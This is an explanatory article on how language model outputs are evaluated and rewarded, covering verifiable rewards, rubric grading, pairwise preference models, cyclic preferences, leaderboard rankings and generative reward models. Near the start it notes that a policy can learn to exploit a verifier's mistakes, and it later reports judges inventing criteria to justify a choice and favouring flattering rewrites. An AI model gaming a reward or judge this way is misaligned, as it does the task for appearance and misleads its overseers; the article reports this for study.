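Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy with rewards from a verifier, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Developers have used it widely for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer. In GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, the policy writes several responses to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so the 4 correct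 ones become more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are incorrect, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

This signal suits reasoning partly because developers don't need human comparisons and can use one reference answer to grade any number of new responses. A friendly tone also doesn't raise the reward, so the friendly response that miscounted the primes gets 0. And since the verifier checks only the final answer, the policy can find solution steps that no person has demonstrated. A policy can still learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes, particularly if the verifier is itself a language model.

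RLVR also requires an answer that a program can check. For code, a set of tests can replace the reference answer. Software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a proof in ordinary prose has no final answer to extract, and two valid proofs may have little in common. Liu and colleagues left proofs and open-ended questions out of their test set, along with numerical questions where it was unclear how close an answer had to be to count as correct. A verifier could extract the conclusion of a legal opinion, but as Al Zubaer and colleagues point out, an opinion can reach the correct conclusion even when its analysis is missing or faulty.

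### Rubrics for tasks with no single right answer

A rubric can cover many of these tasks because it lists what a good response must contain or avoid. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several qualities separately, from atomic rubrics, whose criteria all have yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses atomic rubrics. Doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 conversations about health, and a language model checks each response against the criteria for its conversation. OpenAI reported a score of 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for its newer model o3.

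Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models. They gave a language model about 40,000 questions in medicine and science with reference answers, and had it write a rubric for each question, with seven or eight criteria on average. Each criterion had to be checkable on its own. The language model also labelled it as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a likely mistake. The score is

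score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The team worded pitfalls so that a response earned the points by avoiding the mistake.

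One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of amount) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose a response does the calculation and recommends 150 mEq without explaining why it chose the smaller dose.

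| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Interprets the acid imbalance as severe | 0.3 | No | 0 |
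| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | No | 0 |
| Total | 5.3 | | 3.4 |

The score is 3.4 / 5.3, or 0.64. A response that used the formula and the patient's data correctly but recommended all 780 mEq at once could still score 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32. A plain weighted sum cannot reflect that one error makes the whole answer dangerous.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up points. They used such marks to train a 7-billion-parameter model on some HealthBench conversations, then tested it on others. The model scored 23.9% when the judge used in training had neither a reference nor a rubric, and 31.7% when that judge had a reference answer. It scored 32.0% with rubrics that a language model wrote without seeing a reference, 34.8% with rubrics written by doctors, and 35.9%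 with rubrics that a language model wrote from a reference.

The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than marking against a reference, but their scores, 32.0% and 31.7%, hardly differ. Most of the gain came from giving the judge either a rubric or a reference, and the best result came from using the reference to write the rubric. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which may favour models trained on rubrics. But rubric training improved results on a multiple-choice science test too, by up to 7% relative to training on plain marks, so the benefit isn't confined to tests graded by rubric.

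The choice of criteria mattered more than the weights. Removing the importance labels did not lower the score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them in a separate comparison), but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Using one generic rubric for every prompt also worked less well than writing a rubric for each prompt.

Later research has applied rubrics to individual reasoning steps and let their criteria change during training. Chen, Han and colleagues attribute the interest in changing criteria partly to earlier evidence that fixed rubrics approximate complicated rewards poorly. Another method, DeCE, extracts its criteria from a reference answer and checks a response's correctness and completeness separately. Al Zubaer and colleagues report that DeCE's scores on a set of legal questions correlated with experts' judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for ordinary pointwise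 scores.

A rubric and a reference both give the grader information about a prompt, prepared in advance, and mistakes in either lead to wrong grades. They can also overlap, as when a criterion includes the 150 mEq dose from the reference. Gunjal and colleagues treat RLVR as a special case of rubric grading whose only criterion is that the final answer matches the reference. A reference is an answer, and the judge has to work out which of its features matter, whereas a rubric lists those features without showing an answer. A grader with a rubric and no reference therefore has the same inputs as a reward model, plus a list of criteria.

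For the poem for the retiring colleague, the criteria might be that it names the colleague, mentions something from their career and stays under twelve lines. Two poems with no lines in common could both meet these criteria, and a poem could meet them all and still be dull.

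## How does a preference model predict which of two responses people will choose?

A preference model usually reads the prompt and both responses as one text, then returns a choice or the probability that people will prefer one response. It can therefore check a claim in one response against the matching claim in the other. A reward model has to reduce each response to a number before the two can be compared.

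### Reading two responses together

Three models from 2023 produce the verdict in different ways. PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, computes how strongly it prefers one response to the other, without writing any text. PandaLM names the better response or declares a tie, and adds a short explanation. JudgeLM, which was trained on GPT-4's judgments, writes a score for each response and then its reasons. A reward model also scores responses, but JudgeLM reads both before scoring either, so the score for one response can change when the other response does.

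Developers can also get a probability from a model that answers "A" or "B" by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two letters as its next token. The result measures the model's confidence in its verdict. It matches the share of people who would choose A only if the developers trained or adjusted the model to make it match.

Developers can train a comparator on human choices with the loss −log P(chosen over rejected). A reward model uses the same loss, except that its P must come from the difference between two separate scores.

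More recent pairwise judges write a long assessment before choosing a response. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that works in four steps. It lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, checks both responses against each criterion, and picks a winner. For the question about primes below 30, it should mark the different counts (10 and 9) as material and the friendlier tone as immaterial, and so choose the bare "10".

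A judge can also choose a response first and then invent criteria to justify the choice. To discourage this, the team gave the language model that wrote the criteria for the training examples only the prompt and the list of differences, not the responses themselves. In the final stage of training, the judge earned a reward only when it chose the right response, and the reward was larger when its differences and criteria matched those the team had already verified.

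The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.1 on RewardBench and 76.1 on RM-Bench, a test in which differences in style can mislead evaluators. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, scored 90.4 and 67.7 on the same tests. Comparing responses directly may help most when the important difference is small and a more obvious one is irrelevant. But the team did not compare its judge with Skywork's stronger reward models from 2025. The judge also writes out its reasoning, which could account for part of the gain on RM-Bench.

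Direct comparison can also magnify differences that don't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. Four open language models then switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when they compared the pair, and about 9% of the time when they scored each response alone. In another test, the models were supposed to judge responses on formatting instructions, and both responses followed all of them. The prompt allowed ties, but the models declared one in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When they graded the responses separately, they gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases.

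Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n responses, so 8 responses need 28 comparisons, or 56 if the developer runs each pair in both orders to cancel a judge's bias towards one position. A reward model needs 8 passes, one per response. A knockout tournament finds a winner in 7 comparisons, but if the choices are inconsistent, the winner may depend on how the responses are paired.

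### What one score cannot express

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.6. Circular preferences like these are called intransitive. A reward model has to give each response one score, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a probability of 0.6 requires a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between two scores. So A must score 0.41 more than B, B 0.41 more than C, and C 0.41 more than A. This is impossible because A would have to score about 1.22 more than itself. The best Bradley-Terry training can do is give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

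Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Data can break this rule even when the preferences don't form a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6 each, scores that fit both probabilities imply that A beats C with probability 0.69. If the true probability is also 0.6, no scores can fit all three exactly.

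Such a misfit can change the order of the responses. Consider these invented probabilities:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 60% | 115 |
| B | 45% | – | 90% | 135 |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 50 |

Suppose a majority prefers response A to B and to C, but B beats C by such a wide margin that B has the most wins overall. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the responses by total wins, so it puts B first. Xing constructs a similar case in which people easily notice one difference between responses and barely notice another. *Differential Voting* (2026) compares the Bradley-Terry ranking to the Borda count, a voting method that awards a candidate points for every rival it is ranked above. When people have different preferences, training on their pooled data with the Bradley-Terry loss tends to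 give a Borda-like order, which may not match the majority's choice in each pair.

Cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three poems for the retiring colleague.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funny | Warm | Short |
| 2 | Warm | Short | Funny |
| 3 | Short | Funny | Warm |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the funny poem to the warm one, groups 1 and 2 prefer the warm poem to the short one, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the short poem to the funny one. Each poem therefore loses one vote by two to one. If people follow their own group's ranking only 80% of the time, the majorities fall from 67% to 60%, as in the cycle above. The mathematician Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes the same explanation for cycles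 in a single language model's choices, which may follow different consistent orderings on different occasions.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's rankings follow a certain random model, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real rankings are not random, though, since most people prefer a clear answer to a garbled one. The guarantee can also be weak for small sets of responses. In one case of the proof, the guaranteed probability of a cycle doesn't reach 50% until there are about 6,400 responses.

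### Models and training methods that allow cycles

A joint comparator can represent a cycle because it computes the probability for each pair separately. The probability it gives that one response will be chosen over the other can also change when their order is swapped, but developers can remove this inconsistency by averaging over both orders.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes the general preference model, which gives each response several numbers instead of one. With two numbers, x and y, the strength of the preference for response i over response j is

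s(i, j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

and the logistic function turns s into a probability. Swapping the responses changes only the sign of s, so the probabilities for the two orders always add up to 1. If y is 1 for every response, s is xᵢ − xⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model with x as the score. If the three responses are points spaced evenly around a circle, each one beats the next, as in rock, paper, scissors. A circle with a radius of 0.68 gives the probability of 0.6.

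The network processes each response only once, since the formula for s is simple arithmetic. This avoids most of the computation a joint comparator needs, but the network no longer processes the two responses together.

On test sets of cyclic preferences, the general preference model predicted the choices almost perfectly and did far better than a Bradley-Terry model. Its developers built these cycles by changing the criterion from one pair of responses to the next, for example by comparing one pair on honesty and another on helpfulness. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but it does not measure how often people's preferences contain them.

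If preferences form a cycle, a policy can't simply learn to produce the best response, because there isn't one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore replaces the goal of a high score with a game between two policies. As *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) explains, developers first train a preference model on comparisons and then solve a minimax problem. They look for the policy whose responses do best against the strongest possible opponent. In symbols, leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, this is

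max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′)

where P(π over π′) is the average probability that people prefer a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither policy can improve its result by changing its responses alone.

In the cycle, a policy that always gives response A loses 60% of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any other policy, so it is the equilibrium. In the table where A beats both other responses, the equilibrium is to give A every time, whereas a policy trained to maximise a Bradley-Terry score would give B. So Nash learning can lead to a different policy from Bradley-Terry training even without a cycle.

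### How often cycles occur

The best human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better response. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, and separated the log odds into a part that a single score per model can reproduce and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance, so single scores don't fit perfectly. But the misfit is small, and no individual cycle stood out. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence for a misfit was weaker (p = 0.06).

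In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference models more flexible than Bradley-Terry predict Arena votes better. On about 1.8 million votes, a general preference model reduced prediction error on unseen votes by at most about 0.02% relative to Bradley-Terry, and did worse on pairs of language models missing from its training data.

Both analyses concern whole language models and pool votes over many prompts. Cycles among responses to one prompt could be more common, but there is little human data on them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists.

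LLM judges are easier to test for intransitive choices, meaning choices that no ranking could produce. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had judges compare three models' responses to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo made intransitive choices on 4% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive choices in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge, and in 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version.

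Many of these cycles are probably mistakes by the judges, since stronger judges produce fewer of them. Xu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the order of the responses. Training a flexible model on such choices may teach it the judges' errors. On present evidence, a preference model's ability to compare details is a better reason to use one than its ability to represent cycles.

### Whose choice does the probability predict?

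Disagreement among people limits how accurate any preference model can be. If 67% of people choose response B, even a perfect model can match only 67% of individual votes on that pair.

The best-known figures on agreement come from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. Huyen reports that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

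GPT-4 could agree with people more often (85%) than they agree with each other (81%) without having better judgment than they do. If 90% of people prefer A, a judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), because either of them may be in the minority. If people agree with each other 81% of the time on average, a perfect predictor of the majority would match between 81% and 89% of individual votes, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread over the pairs of responses. GPT-4's 85% is within that range.

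Many of the MT-Bench choices were also easy, because the responses came from models as far apart in ability as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* used votes on responses from 20 leading models. On its hard prompts, the most accurate evaluator, a combination of several LLM judges, matched 68.6% of votes. GPT-4o, which is newer than the GPT-4 in the 2023 paper, matched 67.7%. The earlier 85% figure is a poor guide to how well judges predict votes when strong models give responses of similar quality, though the drop doesn't mean that judges got worse, because the questions, voters and models were all different.

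Some later comparisons between LLM judges and people are also misleading, because they measure how often the judge agrees with a majority but how often people agree with each other. A majority is easier to predict than an individual because it averages out some of the disagreement. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed 56% of the time, while the LLM judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time. The paper also makes a fairer comparison by testing the judge and one person against the remaining people. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of these tests.

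A prediction that 60% of people will choose one response doesn't explain why people disagree. Everyone might find the two responses nearly equal, or 60% might firmly prefer one and 40% the other. Xing adds the possibility that one response is much better but few people notice, for example because the other contains a subtle error. More votes won't distinguish a small difference from an overlooked one, but the time people take to decide might help. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The task was visual, so the pattern may not hold when people read long answers.

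A developer can model individual preferences by giving the model information about the reader. In the example with three poems, where people follow their own group's ranking 80% of the time, a model given the reader's group can predict 80% of choices, compared with 60% for a model that pools the groups.

Training such a model requires data that record which person made each choice. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), Arena's data don't identify the voter, and one person may have cast several votes. A smaller dataset, PRISM, contains ratings from 1,396 people, each of whom compared two to four responses on one screen.

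Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, studied the effect of pooling ratings from 14 characters played by a language model, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. They predicted each character's rating of a response from the scores of ten LLM judges. The predictions explained 57.5% of the variation when each rating came from a randomly chosen character, and 69.5% when the ratings of all 14 were averaged. For single characters, the result ranged from 44% for the child to 69% for a student, so a model of one person isn't always more accurate than a pooled one. Real people may also be less predictable than characters played by a language model.

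### From choices to a ranking of models

Arena turns its votes into a ranking by giving each language model a Bradley-Terry score. Reward models use the same formula to score a single response, but Arena uses it to score a language model across all prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Arena doesn't rank models by the share of votes they win because this would overrate a model that has mostly faced weak opponents. A Bradley-Terry score takes the strength of the opponents into account.

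AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge instead of Arena's voters. The judge compares each model's responses with those of one fixed baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo, rather than those of many opponents. AlpacaEval then ranks the models by their win rate against this baseline. Huyen reports a correlation of 0.98 between this ranking and Arena's.

Comparing every model with a single baseline takes fewer comparisons, but it makes the ranking depend on the baseline. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Then A ranks first when B is the baseline, B when C is the baseline, and C when A is the baseline. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and found no complete cycle when they averaged over both orders of the responses, but the win rates were inconsistent enough for a different baseline to change the ranking.

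When the team had every model face every other and calculated Bradley-Terry scores, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Adding a model to a full tournament of 64 would take about 63 matches, each over the whole set of instructions. The team's other method picks opponents close to the new model's estimated strength and would need about 6 matches.

A judge can rank models well even if it often fails to predict individual votes. LMArena's combined judge matched only 68.6% of votes on hard prompts, but its ranking of 20 models had a 96.5% correlation with the ranking from human votes. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but errors that consistently favour one model's style do not.

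The order of models' scores is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between related models are more lopsided than their scores imply. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Similar models may share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the few differences decide the vote. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard, moving no model more than three places. But a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one should compare them directly. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 votes are enough to find the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

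A single ranking also hides differences between users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) examines whether the top-ranked models serve a varied population, since a sizeable group could prefer a lower-ranked model to all of the top ones. Someone choosing a model for legal work in Portuguese may learn little from votes cast mainly on other tasks in English.

A ranking based on preferences also doesn't show whether the chosen answers were right. LMArena points out that correctness and human preference "do not necessarily align". Suppose one model always answers like response B in the primes example, with a friendly explanation and a wrong count, and another always gives only the correct number. If 67% of voters prefer the friendly answers, the model that is always wrong leads by about 120 points on the Elo scale that Arena uses.

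Arena lets voters mark both responses as bad, but Bradley-Terry scores depend only on how models do against each other. An analyst can either leave these votes out or count them as ties. If they count as ties, two bad answers affect the ranking in the same way as two equally good ones.

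## Can one kind of evaluator do the work of another?

A developer can often convert one kind of evaluator's output into another's with simple arithmetic, as Arena does when it turns votes into scores. But the arithmetic can't add information. A preference computed from two reward scores, for example, still comes from a model that scored each response separately. A developer can also prompt one language model to act as all three kinds of evaluator, but the scores it gives often contradict its choices between responses.

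### Converting scores, choices and references

The easiest conversion turns a Bradley-Terry reward model into a preference model by applying the logistic function σ to the gap between two scores. In the primes example, a gap of 0.7 became a 67% preference for response B. These preferences can't form a cycle, and they almost never contain a tie, because two scores are rarely exactly equal.

A reward model can give different scores to equally good answers. If the prompt asks for any prime number below 30, "7" and "23" are both right, but a reward model might score them 1.4 and 0.9 and so predict that 62% of people prefer 7. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) calls this oversensitivity and studied it in four leading reward models, using prompts with several acceptable answers. Treating responses with similar scores as tied improved the balance between separating good responses from bad ones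 and rating equally good ones the same. The developer has to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie, which, according to the paper, depends on how training uses the scores.

Converting choices into scores requires an opponent. If a response beats a fixed opponent with probability p, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score log(p / (1 − p)) above the opponent's, so B's 67% win rate against A gives the gap of 0.7. The result can depend on the opponent, as with AlpacaEval's baseline. In an earlier example, A beat B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beat C 90% of the time, so B would score higher than A with C as the opponent, even though A usually beat B.

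| Fixed opponent | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.20 | −0.41 | A |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | −2.20 | A |
| C | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0 | B |

A weak opponent causes a different problem if the developer uses the win rate itself as the score. A response 3 points better than the opponent wins 95% of the time, and one 5 points better wins 99% of the time. These win rates hardly differ, although people comparing the two responses directly would choose the better one 88% of the time.

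A developer who has a reference answer but only a preference model could enter the reference as the second response. This changes the question from "Is the response right?" to "Is it better than the reference?" In the primes example, the reference is a bare "10", and the preference model gives response B a 67% chance of beating it even though B's count is wrong. A correct response that lists all ten primes would probably beat the reference too, so beating it doesn't show that a response is correct. Comparing against a reference this way makes more sense for a retirement poem, where a good reference poem can be the standard to beat.

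A reference-based judge can be used to choose between two responses when one passes and the other fails. If both pass or both fail, its verdicts don't show which is better.

The prompt itself can also serve as the reference. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FLIP, in which a language model reads only the response and guesses which prompt produced it. The score is the word overlap between the guess and the real prompt. FLIP is therefore a reward model in its inputs and output, but it computes the score like an older reference-based measure.

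The team tested FLIP with 13 small language models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. Each had to find the best of four responses, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The models averaged 34.5% with FLIP, 17.3% when they rated each response and 19.7% when they compared pairs. The last two averages are below chance, which suggests that the models often gave tied or unusable verdicts. Whether rating or comparing pairs worked better varied by model. Mistral 7B did better with pairs (27.3%) than with ratings (7.9%), while Qwen3 8B did better with ratings (32.2%) than with pairs (24.8%).

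Most of FLIP's advantage came from detecting responses that had strayed from the prompt, where it scored 59.6%. It scored only 27.9% on factual accuracy and 27.2% on maths. The primes example shows why, since a response that counts 9 primes leads to much the same guessed prompt as one that counts 10. The bare answer "10" also gives the model almost nothing to guess from. For similar reasons, the team left out a set of prompts with one-word answers and safety prompts where the right response is a refusal.

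### When a judge's scores contradict its choices

An LLM judge can score two responses separately and then compare them directly, so researchers can test whether the two methods agree. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *TrustJudge* on 10,800 pairs of responses. The questions came from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts taken from real users, and the responses came from strong and weak language models. Judges scored each response from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differed, the team recorded a tie.

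The team counts a conflict whenever the scores and the comparison don't give the same result. There are three ways this can happen:

- One response has the higher score but loses the comparison.
- One response has the higher score but the comparison is a tie.
- The scores are equal but the comparison has a winner.

The conflict ratio is the share of pairs in conflict. It counts mild mismatches involving ties as well as reversals, so a ratio of 25% doesn't mean the lower-scored response won a quarter of the comparisons.

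The team also checked the comparisons within groups of four or five responses for contradictions. Contradictions include cycles and cases where a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. The non-transitivity ratio is the share of groups with at least one contradiction.

| Judge | Conflict ratio | Conflict ratio with TrustJudge | Contradictory groups of four | Contradictory groups of four with TrustJudge |
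|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

Wang and colleagues blame many of the conflicts on the coarse scale. A judge assigns a probability to each possible score before it writes one, but the written score doesn't show how those probabilities were distributed. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave a travel blog post a 62% probability of scoring 3 and a 38% probability of scoring 4. The written score would be 3, but the probability-weighted average is 3.38. A second post with a 95% probability of scoring 3 and a 5% probability of scoring 4 would also get a written 3, although its weighted average is only 3.05.

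With TrustJudge, the judge scores each answer on a 100-point scale. The method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. For comparisons, it adds up the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across both orders of the two answers and picks the most likely outcome. This removes many unnecessary ties. If a judge strongly prefers A in one order and slightly prefers B in the other, the old method records a tie, while TrustJudge picks A.

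Neither change requires retraining the judge, but the developer needs access to its probabilities. The changes reduced contradictions between comparisons much more than conflicts between scores and comparisons, where GPT-4o's conflict ratio fell by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining conflicts may again involve ties, since finely graded scores are rarely equal. Others probably occur because a judge is influenced by different features when it sees two responses together. In experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, for example, assertive rewriting swayed comparisons more than separate scores.

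A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. A judge that always preferred the longer response would never contradict itself. But TrustJudge also raised the comparisons' agreement with the human-checked labels, from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest Llama judge and from 80.4% to 81.6% for the largest.

How a judge scores responses can also affect a model trained on its choices. In a further experiment, the team used judges' scores to label responses as preferred or rejected, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on them with DPO. Scores averaged over a 100-point scale led to a win rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 20.9% for written scores on a five-point scale. After AlpacaEval's correction for response length, the win rates were 20.5% and 19.1%, so part of the gain came from longer responses.

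### Reward models that write before they score

A generative reward model can play several parts because it reads whatever the developer puts in the prompt and can end its written assessment with either a score or a choice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, which works as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and one or more responses, and writes criteria that suit them.
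2. It writes a critique of the responses based on those criteria.
3. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.
4. During training, the program checks the scores against a label that records the best response. The model earns 1 if that response has the highest score and −1 if it doesn't.

Reinforcement learning then makes the assessments that led to correct verdicts more likely. The program in the last step is a verifier that uses the label as its reference answer, so DeepSeek-GRM learns to judge much as a reasoning model learns to solve maths problems. Nobody has to write the ideal criteria or critique, though the team first trained the model on assessments that an earlier DeepSeek model had written and whose scores matched the labels.

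Removing the criteria lowered DeepSeek-GRM's average score over four sets of tests from 69.9 to 67.5. But criteria can be poor. When GPT-4o wrote its own, its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons hardly changed (76.1% without them and 75.9% with them). It reached 77.8% with criteria that had already led to correct verdicts.

A generative model can also write several different assessments of the same response. DeepSeek-GRM adds up their scores, so 32 assessments on a 10-point scale give totals from 32 to 320, which distinguish between responses more finely than a single score. A second, conventional reward model can estimate which assessments are sound and filter out the worse half. Running a conventional reward model repeatedly on the same response doesn't help, because it returns the same score every time.

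The team trained several kinds of evaluator from the same 27-billion-parameter base model, on data as similar as possible. RMB, one of the tests, covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Evaluator | Average of four tests | Tasks with a correct answer | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 68.6 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| Pairwise model that returns only a number | 69.0 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | 69.9 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
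| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 assessments | 71.0 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 assessments with the worse half removed | 72.8 | 63.2 | 70.3 |

DeepSeek-GRM scored higher on average than the Bradley-Terry model, but the results differed greatly between tasks. The Bradley-Terry model did better on tasks with a correct answer, even against 32 filtered assessments from DeepSeek-GRM. It also did slightly better on the helpfulness parts of RMB. Its low RMB total came from harmlessness, where it picked the best of several responses 33.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for DeepSeek-GRM. A developer who only needs to rank answers by helpfulness would gain little from DeepSeek-GRM's written assessments.

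A generative reward model needs much more computation than a model that scores a response in a single pass through the network, because it needs roughly one pass for every token it writes. Generating 32 assessments of 500 tokens each takes about 16,000 passes. Liu and colleagues say that this inefficiency prevents large-scale use in reinforcement learning. Running the assessments in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total computation. The extra computation may be easier to justify for occasional evaluation. On RewardBench, 32 assessments from the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5, about the same as one assessment from a 671-billion-parameter version (88.4), although the larger version had received less training as a judge.

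*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to pairwise choices. The team first trained a judge to imitate the reasoning that the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote out for 707 difficult comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge when its final choice matched the label. In one example, the task is to list 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. The judge rejects a well-presented response that puts 9.11 first, after working out that 9.9 is larger.

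Think-J's advantage over Bradley-Terry reward models depended on the base model. When both were trained on the same comparisons, Think-J scored 84.1 on RewardBench and the Bradley-Terry model 83.9 with Llama 3 8B as the base. With Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 85.3 and 77.3. Written reasoning may help more when the training data contain mistakes. Huang and colleagues divided a dataset into four groups by quality. The Bradley-Terry model matched or beat Think-J on the two cleaner groups, but on the others its accuracy dropped sharply, even below random guessing, while Think-J's results were steadier.

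An evaluator that writes a critique and then passes it to a scoring layer doesn't necessarily get the same benefits from writing more critiques. CLoud, which works this way, averaged 68.5 with one critique and 68.8 with eight in the DeepSeek comparison. Its scores barely changed even though the critiques varied a great deal.

For tasks with a correct answer, Liu and colleagues turned DeepSeek-GRM into a reference-based judge by adding that answer to its prompt. This raised its accuracy from 59.8% to 91.6%. Having it write 32 assessments without the answer had raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, so on these tasks the extra assessments did not come close to replacing the answer.

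### Why evaluation metrics and reward models remain separate

In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Sebastian Gehrmann argues that metrics such as BLEU and COMET do essentially the same job as reward models. To measure how often the two fields cite each other, he sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the papers they cited for words such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations went to the other field, while almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers went to other work on reward models. The pattern was stable from year to year, though keywords are a crude way to sort papers.

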